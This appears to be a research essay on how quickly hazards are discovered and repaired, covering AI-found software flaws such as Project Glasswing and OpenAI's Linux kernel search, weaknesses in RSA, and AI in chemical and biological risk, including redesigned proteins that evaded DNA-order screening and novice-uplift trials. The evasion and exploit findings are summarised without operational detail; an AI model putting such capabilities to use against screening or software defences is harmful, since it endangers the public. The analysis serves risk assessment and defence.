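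Steinhardt leaves open whether years are the right unit for measuring the rate of catastrophes. World economic output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, there should be many more per decade now. Steinhardt does not see this increase in the data. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines and five wars large enough to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity, and the second half had one of each. But better food production and a long peace between great powers could have hidden a growing danger from technology, and we cannot tell from a count of deaths whether they did.

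### Who found the hazards

The samples in earlier sections also contain information about finders, but they define the finder in different ways.

| Sample | What the records identify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary materials | Source of the first credible warning | A factory inspector, a government chemist, university chemists, and makers and carriers |
| Seven scientific findings and fears | Who first recognised the danger | Scientists in every case |
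| 462 withdrawn medicines | Best evidence before withdrawal | Doctors' case reports for 71% |
| US drug label changes in 2010 | Evidence behind the change, and who initiated it | Doctors' and patients' reports contributed to 52% of the safety issues; manufacturers initiated 58% of changes and the FDA 42% |
| Linux kernel bugs | Who repaired the bug | The developer who had introduced it, for 30% |
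| 207 exploits in the RAND study | Who held the exploit | One private group, because the study used its records |
| 18 flaws exploited before disclosure | Who used the flaw before it was public | Attackers, because the study looked for attacks |
| 69 designs in the NIST competition | Who broke the design | Researchers, whom NIST had invited to try |

The 58 per cent for drug manufacturers and Qu's 30 per cent for kernel developers do not measure who noticed the hazard first. A company may change a label because doctors reported a problem, and a developer may repair a bug that a user or an automated test found. We therefore cannot conclude from these figures that drug companies are better at catching their own mistakes. We also cannot use the last three rows to compare types of finder, because the researchers' choice of sample determined the result.

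Comparisons within a sample are safer. For example, case reports were the best evidence for a much smaller share of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 2000s than of those launched in the 1950s. The definition stayed the same, so the difference probably reflects a real move towards trials and other formal studies, although truncation affects the newest drugs. Another fair comparison is between the withdrawn medicines, whose dangers mostly came to light when patients were harmed, and CFCs, whose danger chemists worked out in advance.

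None of the samples shows which groups are best at finding hazards, because none records how hard each group searched. Doctors may report most drug harms simply because they see most of the patients. A proper comparison would count the hazards each group found for a given amount of effort, in the same material and over the same period. Even that comparison would miss attackers who were never caught, so the absence of attackers from the histories of materials and medicines is weak evidence that they found nothing.

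## Old flaws that AI systems have found

Since 2025, people using AI systems have found software flaws that earlier searches had missed for up to 27 years. In an early case, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Heelan audited part of the Linux kernel and then tested whether o3, an OpenAI model, could find the same bugs. Without any other software tools, o3 also found a bug that nobody had reported. In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told a security conference about several serious Linux flaws found with the company's programming tool, Claude Code. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports that Carlini had never found a flaw of that kind before.

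### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets organisations that maintain important software use the company's most capable models to search that software for flaws. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. They used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it could help attackers as well as defenders. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

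Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. Such tests can run a line repeatedly without supplying the input that makes it fail, but a careful reader may see that the line is wrong. The maintainers had repaired both flaws before Anthropic announced them.

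A search that finds thousands of flaws should turn up a few this old, provided that some of the code is old enough. Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted a curve to flaws found before such models existed. On that curve, half of all flaws last less than 2.9 years, about one in 46 lasts at least 16 years, and about one in 640 lasts at least 27. Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how old a typical find is.

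Outsiders should eventually be able to work out the typical age of these flaws. When Anthropic fully discloses a flaw, the entry includes its location and the version of the code that the model examined, but not the date the flaw entered the code. Researchers could trace that date from the repair, as they did for older flaws.

### From suspected flaws to repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update under the same title, reported that about 50 partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

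Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those serious-looking flaws. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but that only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were serious. Mythos Preview's reports were therefore much more reliable about whether a flaw existed than about how serious it was.

Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. It said the number was low because most reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows for a repair, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

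Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) has the latest figures, which cover flaws of every severity up to 2 November. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded comparable figures for reports and repairs in May.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
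| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that have been repaired has doubled, but seven out of eight still had no known repair in November. The 629 repairs are fixes that maintainers have released, and many users may not have installed them. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by then, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through those firms' checks. Some of the other 4,147 confirmed findings were already known or not worth reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

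Organizations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies using a weaker public model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster repairs largely to who makes them, since open-source projects usually depend on volunteers who must first check a stranger's report.

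### Disputes over the numbers

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 study of how often people rediscover flaws, criticized the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the widespread belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He found it strange that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. One reader replied that, without the same unpublished data, Schneier could not know that Mythos was no better.

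Anthropic had explained two weeks earlier that publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so it intended to wait until repairs were widely in place. In the meantime, it publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can later check the full description against the fingerprint, which makes it very hard for Anthropic to alter a finding afterwards. The ledger addresses only part of Schneier's objection, because a fingerprint cannot show that a flaw is real and because by November the ledger had 7,349 entries, against 37,966 suspected flaws.

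The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws since then. It also counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited two of those flaws.

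Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against the dashboard and found that the 217 were flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the dashboard's 629 included every repair that Anthropic knew maintainers had released. The dashboard's figure is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that the confirmation rate, which had risen to 94.2 per cent, covers only the 17 per cent of findings that outside firms had reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and there is no good reason to apply their rate to the rest.

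Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that proved to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck therefore misreads a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Other people do sometimes find a flaw first, though. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck found several repairs that predated Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL flaw that another finder, AISLE, had discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

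Maintainers' experience is mixed. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had reviewed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided. That is far worse than the 94.2 per cent confirmation rate suggests, but the two figures measure different things. The outside firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, and Anthropic has been sending some projects unchecked findings in bulk at their request.

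In October Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" and launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers get findings sooner this way but do more of the checking. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's questions about the criticism when the article appeared.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI published the results of a larger search of a single program, the Linux kernel, on 4 November 2026. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an unreleased model found 948 separate flaws, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The model also wrote a proposed repair for each one. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Kovacs (2026) calculates in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI* that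 this is about $1,280 per flaw, excluding the time people spent reviewing the results.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the model began with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines. It then wrote 1,169 working exploits. Several relied on the same underlying flaw, so grouping them by flaw left 948. This figure is much more reliable than Anthropic's 37,966 suspected flaws because it counts only flaws with a working exploit, while Anthropic's includes every crash or suspicion before anyone has checked it.

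In July an earlier OpenAI model had found 166 such flaws for about $514,000, or nearly $3,100 each. The October run found more than five times as many at less than half the cost per flaw, even though kernel developers had spent three more months repairing the code. If flaws had been close to running out, the second search should have been harder. But much of the gain presumably came from the stronger model, so the two runs do not show how quickly flaws are running out.

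By the end of the ten-day run and analysis, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws, were preparing repairs for 43 more and were discussing 299 in public. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the publicly discussed share as a third, though it is 31.5 per cent. If the three groups do not overlap, they make up 42.5 per cent of the flaws, and there was no sign that anyone else had noticed the other 545.

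The discussions about a third of the flaws may have started with OpenAI's reports to the maintainers or with Linux developers who found the flaws independently, so those flaws were not necessarily public before OpenAI looked. If a discussion began before OpenAI's run, the flaw was no longer a latent hazard, because others had already found it. Attackers could have read about those flaws too, since Linux developers discuss most repairs on open mailing lists.

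Companies other than OpenAI are also searching this code. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped to find over 1,000 critical flaws in the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued security flaws per release, up from about 500 in the previous several years. OpenAI had started a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits in June to help with the extra work. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers review the AI's findings and help maintainers to fix the flaws.

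### Weaknesses in cryptography

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA encryption with 1,024-bit keys. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and a longer key means a larger number. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), AI agents guided by human experts found both within weeks. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk.

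Cryptographers published RSA in 1977, so the weaknesses could have gone unnoticed for at most 49 years. The danger to users is smaller than one might expect from that figure, because experts had long considered keys of this length too short. NIST told American government agencies to stop signing with them after 2013. Anyone who had followed that advice was already protected from these two weaknesses, although NIST gave it for other reasons.

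Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December 2026 concerns weaknesses in the mathematics underlying cryptography that is still in use. Researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses "have always existed". The companies do not make clear whether they found the same ones. If they did, the second discovery came within months of the first, and others could probably repeat it. Even if they did not, both companies succeeded at about the same time, which suggests that neither depended on rare luck.

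Both companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes that should also withstand quantum computers. The companies published their own statement three days later, so some defenders received advice before they had a public explanation from them.

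Outsiders could check very little of the statement. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which online finance relies on.

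The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cyber security agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. The agency has its own cryptographers, so its confirmation makes exaggeration by the companies much less likely, but other users cannot tell from it how much time they have.

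We cannot calculate the discovery lag without knowing which algorithms are affected and when the companies found the weaknesses. We also cannot rule out that someone found them earlier and kept them secret, as happened with differential cryptanalysis.

Replacement is easier in this case than it was for many older hazards because the new standards already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. Even these companies, which have strong security teams and knew about the problem in advance, expect to need months. Smaller organisations will probably need longer, and many do not yet know which of their systems use the affected mathematics.

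### Who found the flaws, and who learned first

| Finding | Finder | Age of the flaw | Who learned first, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws | Anthropic | 27 and 16 years | The maintainers, who repaired both before the announcement |
| 948 Linux kernel flaws | OpenAI, and other people for some of them | Radar Digital gives none | Varies: developers were discussing 299 in public by the end of the run |
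| 1,024-bit RSA | Google DeepMind | At most 49 years | Users had long-standing advice to stop using such keys |
| Cryptography in the December statement | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Cannot be dated while the algorithms are secret | The US government |

Most of the organizations that found these flaws had built the AI models they used. They had early access, money for long searches and expert staff to check the results. The maintainers who have to fix the flaws usually had none of these, though Mozilla and other Glasswing partners show that software makers can find flaws in their own products when they get the same tools.

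Defenders seem to have learned of most of these flaws before attackers did, but this record, like the older ones, omits flaws that attackers found and kept secret. The low number of known attacks on the flaws Anthropic catalogued is encouraging, but researchers can count only detected attacks.

### Limits of the published record

AI developers have commercial reasons to publish striking successes rather than expensive searches that found nothing, so the published cost per flaw probably comes from searches that went well. Secrecy also hides successes. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's ledger leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs in its own products. The ledger may therefore miss much of what Glasswing has achieved.

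Two independent searches of the same code would give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, which a count of the flaws found does not. Suppose one search finds 900 flaws and another finds 600, including 300 that the first also found. The first search caught half of what the second found, so it probably caught about half of all the flaws, and the program had roughly 1,800. Models with similar training would tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make this estimate too low. OpenAI's July and October runs are a poor test of this method because the code changed between them.

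It is also unclear how many of these flaws people would have found with the same effort. The $1.2 million that OpenAI spent on Linux would pay several experts for a year. They would be very unlikely to produce 948 working exploits, but no one has run that comparison. Such a comparison would be most informative for old flaws in programs that few people had examined, where the long delay may be due more to a lack of interest than to the difficulty of the search.

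Code and mathematics are also unusually easy for AI to search. The full text of an open-source program is available, and a model can test a suspected flaw by running the program on an isolated machine. In OpenAI's run, such tests removed 584 of the 2,308 suspected flaws from consideration before anyone had to write an exploit. A computer can check a mathematical proof in a similar way once someone has written it in a suitable language. Confirming a suspicion about asbestos, by contrast, meant following exposed workers for decades.

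## What studies of AI in chemistry and biology show

Checking a suspected danger in chemistry or biology usually means making a substance and measuring its effects, which takes much longer than running a program. AI has therefore produced far more predictions of harm in these fields than confirmed discoveries. The two best-known warnings, from 2022 and 2025, came from researchers studying how people might misuse existing software. Neither team showed that any of its computer designs would cause harm in practice.

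### Two warnings

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, reported that they could redirect their software to design toxic compounds. It proposed known chemical weapons and molecules that were new to them. They made none of these. They had done the work for a Swiss conference on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and they admitted that they had been naive about misuse.

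Chemists had known since the 1930s how toxic nerve agents are, so this was mainly a warning about a tool. According to King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), statistical models that predict a molecule's effects from its structure matured in the 1990s and 2000s. Someone could therefore have raised the same concern at least ten years earlier, though with weaker software. The new molecules would count as latent hazards only if they were as toxic as the software predicted, and no published test has shown that they are.

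Companies that make DNA for laboratories use software to screen orders and catch customers who ask for something dangerous. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that this software could miss genes for dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The gap had probably existed for only a few years, because it depended on recent design tools. People could repair it because it was in software they had built.

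In both cases, people found the hazard while examining AI, whereas in the searches of the Linux kernel, an AI model found hundreds of flaws.

### Closing the gap in DNA screening

Wittmann and Horvitz, both of Microsoft, noticed the gap in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. They approached two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose screening software turned out to have the problem. Then they quietly told a few trusted contacts, including some in the US government. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that a biosecurity official at the White House science office called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

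The team modelled its response on practice in software security. It brought together DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to work on a repair, and kept the problem confidential while they did so. Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. That patch covered only the protein in the case study, so the team then tested dozens of others and improved the tools further. In about July 2024 it notified the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries, and explained where to get the updated software.

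If a remedy was widely available by the time of the July briefing, the protection lag was about nine months, far shorter than for asbestos or leaded petrol. As with CFCs, a few companies could make most of the change. The account comes largely from participants, who have reason to be proud of what they did, but the dates are specific and several organisations were involved.

Even the updated tools missed an average of about 3 per cent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work, according to the *Science* paper. The patch also helps only where a company screens its orders. In February 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that American law did not require companies to do so. A Biden administration order would have made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump rescinded it before the rule took effect, and the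 deadline for a replacement passed without one.

The patch will also become outdated. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience wants someone to repeat the study every six months, since its design tools were already two years old when it was published. One outside expert, in a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, was glad that researchers had recognised the problem early but thought the harder task would be predicting which proteins that do not yet exist might be dangerous.

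Wittmann estimates that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years, much longer than the first repair. Some advisers wanted everything published so that others could build defences, while others wanted the details withheld. A preprint in December 2024 left out many details, and when the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of them.

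The compromise was to publish the findings but entrust the sensitive data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers by potential hazard, and users sign an agreement before they receive any. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, so that they can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The arrangement allows for restrictions to be lifted if the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

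Microsoft knows of no leading scientific journal that had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. Tiered access improves on the choice the mousepox researchers faced in 2001 between publishing their results and withholding them, but it protects only the team's own files. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a broader plan, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, to control access to the design tools themselves, with stricter rules for riskier ones. That plan is harder to carry out because many of the tools are freely available.

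### From a prediction to an effect

*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* argues that protein-design software poses no risk until somebody produces the protein. Before then, a design is a guess about how a molecule would behave. Somebody has to get the materials, make the molecule and test it. Each step can fail, and some give other people a chance to notice.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), including Horvitz, later tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory. A design whose predicted structure closely matched the original did not necessarily work like the original. They concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening. Testing the designs took considerable time, skill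 and money.

This makes the 2025 warning less alarming than it first looked, and the researchers deserve credit for running a test that could have weakened their own finding. But "not reliably" allows for occasional success, and the result describes tools that developers are still improving. The 97 per cent detection rate is also uncertain, because it relies on a computer's estimate of which sequences would work.

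Even a correct and harmless prediction needs this sort of test. King describes how Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that two separate groups of papers together implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No published paper had made the connection. It took a small clinical trial three years later to show that fish oil helped some patients but not others.

Another barrier is tacit skill, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. King lists it among the areas where human scientists are still ahead of AI. In 2025, the US National Academies reviewed how much AI tools for biology add to the risk of misuse and how they could reduce it. The Academies concluded that physically making and testing a design remained a bottleneck.

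Automation could weaken that barrier. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some breakdowns. The person making the request may therefore need much less skill than before, but the laboratory still depends on the skill of others. Turner notes that the published work does not measure how much such a laboratory would help a beginner.

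### Trials with beginners

Trials in which AI helps beginners with known methods provide evidence about access to those methods, but they also show how much AI can help people turn a written answer into a laboratory result.

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology problems, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than beginners using them.

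By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use the model's help to do laboratory work successfully. This account comes from METR (2026), a post by a researcher who helped to run the main laboratory trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial held in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their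 most helpful resource.

The group with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial was too small to show whether AI helped. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent rate.

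Sceptics can fairly point out that AI made little difference to who finished, even in conditions that favoured it. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, training in how to use the models, and versions without the usual safety filters. Sceptics can also point out that real attacks are rare. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that having the skill does not mean wanting to use it.

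Those who are worried reply that this scarcity depends on few people having both the skill and the motive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to people who already have the motive. The trial tested beginners, but most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people.

New evidence has strengthened the more worrying interpretation of the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the AI often gave them wrong advice. Poor lab skills were therefore not the only obstacle, and models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. The trial remains good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about the models of December 2026,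 and nobody has published a repeat of the trial using those models.

### Finding accidental harm sooner

Predicting which compounds are toxic, the ability that Urbina and colleagues warned about, serves mainly to protect people. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues trained a model on more than 866,000 records of chemicals' properties and hazards. Across nine kinds of health hazard, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless chemicals) was between 80 and 95 per cent. Repeating a standard animal test gave the same answer 78 to 96 per cent of the time. The two measures differ slightly, and other toxicologists criticised the quality of the data, but a prediction takes seconds and can be made before the chemical is sold.

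A model with this accuracy still produces many false alarms when few chemicals are harmful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new chemicals are harmful and a model correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group. It will flag 45 harmful chemicals and 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of its warnings will be correct, and it will miss five harmful chemicals. Its warnings are a reasonable guide to which chemicals to test first, but they are wrong too often to be a good basis for bans.

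Such a model can also detect only the kinds of harm it was trained to detect. CFCs would have passed, because toxicity tests do not measure what a gas does to the ozone layer.

Medicines offer a clearer case of software finding a hazard that people had missed. In 2011 Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues mined the FDA's database of side-effect reports and found signs that two common drugs, the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol drug pravastatin, raise blood sugar when taken together. Hospital records for 239 patients supported the finding. Blood sugar rose by an average of 19 milligrams per decilitre, and by 48 in patients with diabetes. Neither drug had this effect alone. Both had been on the American market since the early 1990s, so the discovery lag was nearly 20 years.

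Two years later a team that included Tatonetti and Horvitz looked for the same interaction in web search records from 2010, before the interaction was publicly known. About 10 per cent of people who had searched for both drugs had also searched for terms related to high blood sugar, compared with 5 per cent of those who had searched for only one of the drugs and 4 per cent of those who had searched for only the other. The search records therefore contained evidence of the interaction a year early, but the team already knew which pair of drugs to check. A system monitoring every possible pair would have had to distinguish this one from a huge number of coincidences.

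Paea LePendu and colleagues at Stanford also reported in 2013 that software reading doctors' notes could flag harmful side effects, in most cases before an official alert. In 2007 Mark McClellan, a former head of the FDA, cited an estimate that the records of 100 million patients would have revealed the heart risk of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck withdrew after five years, in about three months. The time would have been saved by having the records in one place, and better software cannot find a pattern in data that nobody has collected or that hospitals will not share.

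Governments have also begun to pay for defences against deliberate threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British programme that will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological dangers, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments. The announcement dates from October, so there are no results yet.

### What nobody has measured

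No published study shows how often AI finds new kinds of danger in chemistry or biology, but OpenAI has started to approach the question indirectly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology and is scored separately on accuracy and novelty. OpenAI treats this ability as a proxy for finding threats that are hard to anticipate. Another of its tests checks whether a model can predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. Both tests are sensible and safe to run, but nobody knows how closely inventing a good method resembles noticing a hazard. A more direct test would risk creating the hazard it was meant to measure, much as with mirror life.

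The evidence on access also has gaps. The published laboratory trials have tested beginners, but experts would waste less time on bad advice and may gain more. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far the usual tests of AI models are from an estimate of real danger. Too few attacks are on record to calibrate such an estimate. Governments also restrict some of what they know, and Anthropic has acknowledged that this is partly why it has a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack, which capabilities matter and how much real-world risk they create.

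Most studies of AI's protective uses look back at harms that researchers already knew about. A fairer test would be to run the software on new drugs and chemicals as they came into use and publish every warning at the time. After some years, researchers could count how many warnings were right and how many harms the software missed, and measure how much sooner it caught the rest.

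## What faster discovery would change

Suppose one discovery in 100 reveals a major hazard. At 200 discoveries a year, scientists would learn of two major hazards a year, or about one every six months. At 2,000 discoveries a year, they would learn of 20, or about one every 18 days. The number of hazards per discovery is the same at both rates, but at the faster rate scientists would learn of 20 hazards in one year instead of ten.

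Most of the historical base rates count hazards per item, such as the share of approved drugs that later gained a serious warning. Research could run ten times faster without changing these rates, but it would still put people under more strain because they would have more hazards to deal with at once. On average, the number of hazards they are dealing with at any moment is the number they find each year multiplied by the years each response takes. If a response takes five years, finding two hazards a year leads to ten responses under way at once, and finding 20 a year leads to 100.

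The number of hazards per discovery can also change with what people look for. When OpenAI had a model search the Linux kernel for ways to take over a computer, nearly everything it confirmed was a hazard. The same effort spent on proving theorems would reveal far fewer hazards.

### A backlog of known hazards

A simple model shows what happens if discovery speeds up and repair does not. It starts with 1,000 latent hazards. Searchers have the same chance of finding each one, and repairers can fix up to 100 a year. If r is the yearly rate of discovery, searchers will have found 1,000 × (1 − e^(−rt)) hazards after t years. The table compares rates of 0.05 and 0.5.

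| End of year | Found in total at 0.05 | Found in total at 0.5 | Backlog at 0.05 | Backlog at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 393 | 0 | 293 |
| 2 | 95 | 632 | 0 | 432 |
| 3 | 139 | 777 | 0 | 477 |
| 4 | 181 | 865 | 0 | 465 |
| 5 | 221 | 918 | 0 | 418 |
| 10 | 393 | 993 | 0 | 0 |

At the slow rate, repairers fix all 49 of the first year's finds and never fall behind. At the fast rate, the backlog reaches 477 at the end of the third year, close to its peak, and repairers catch up only near the end of the tenth. Doubling their capacity to 200 a year would cut the peak to about 234, and raising it to 500 would prevent any backlog.

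Faster discovery cuts the average life of a hazard from 20 years to about five. At the slow rate, a hazard stays undiscovered for 20 years on average, and then someone fixes it at once. At the fast rate, it stays undiscovered for only two years on average, but people then know about it for about three more years before they fix it.

Whether faster discovery lowers the total danger depends on how much more dangerous a hazard becomes once somebody has found it. In this model, it does unless a known hazard is more than about six times as dangerous per year as an undiscovered one. Counting only the first ten years, the threshold is about two, because much of the benefit of finding hazards early comes later.

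The ratio was probably below one for asbestos, since an employer who knows about the dust can at least reduce it. It could be far above six for a software flaw if attackers learn the details before users have the fix. Reporting flaws privately to maintainers helps keep the ratio down.

Recent software data give some idea of how well repair keeps up with discovery. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, charts new flaws that let a stranger break into internet-facing business systems without a login or any action by a user. These rose from about 126 a quarter in 2025 to 617 from July to September 2026. Saxe attributes the rise mostly to defenders finding more bugs, which could be good if they fix them before attackers use them. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta have prevented mass attacks on their products, but each spends hundreds of millions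 of dollars a year to do so.

Most organisations cannot do that. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it. Attackers don't need a committee's approval or next year's budget to act. The model's single repair capacity is therefore too simple, because a backlog can build up at the weakest organisations even when the world has enough engineers overall.

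### Hazards with no repair

Some hazards, such as the toxicity of a mineral, would never leave the backlog. It may be impossible to recall an organism that has spread in the wild, or dangerous knowledge once enough people have it. Some hazards in computing can be only partly fixed. A new cipher protects future messages, but not old ones that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Some devices cannot receive updates, so their owners have to replace them.

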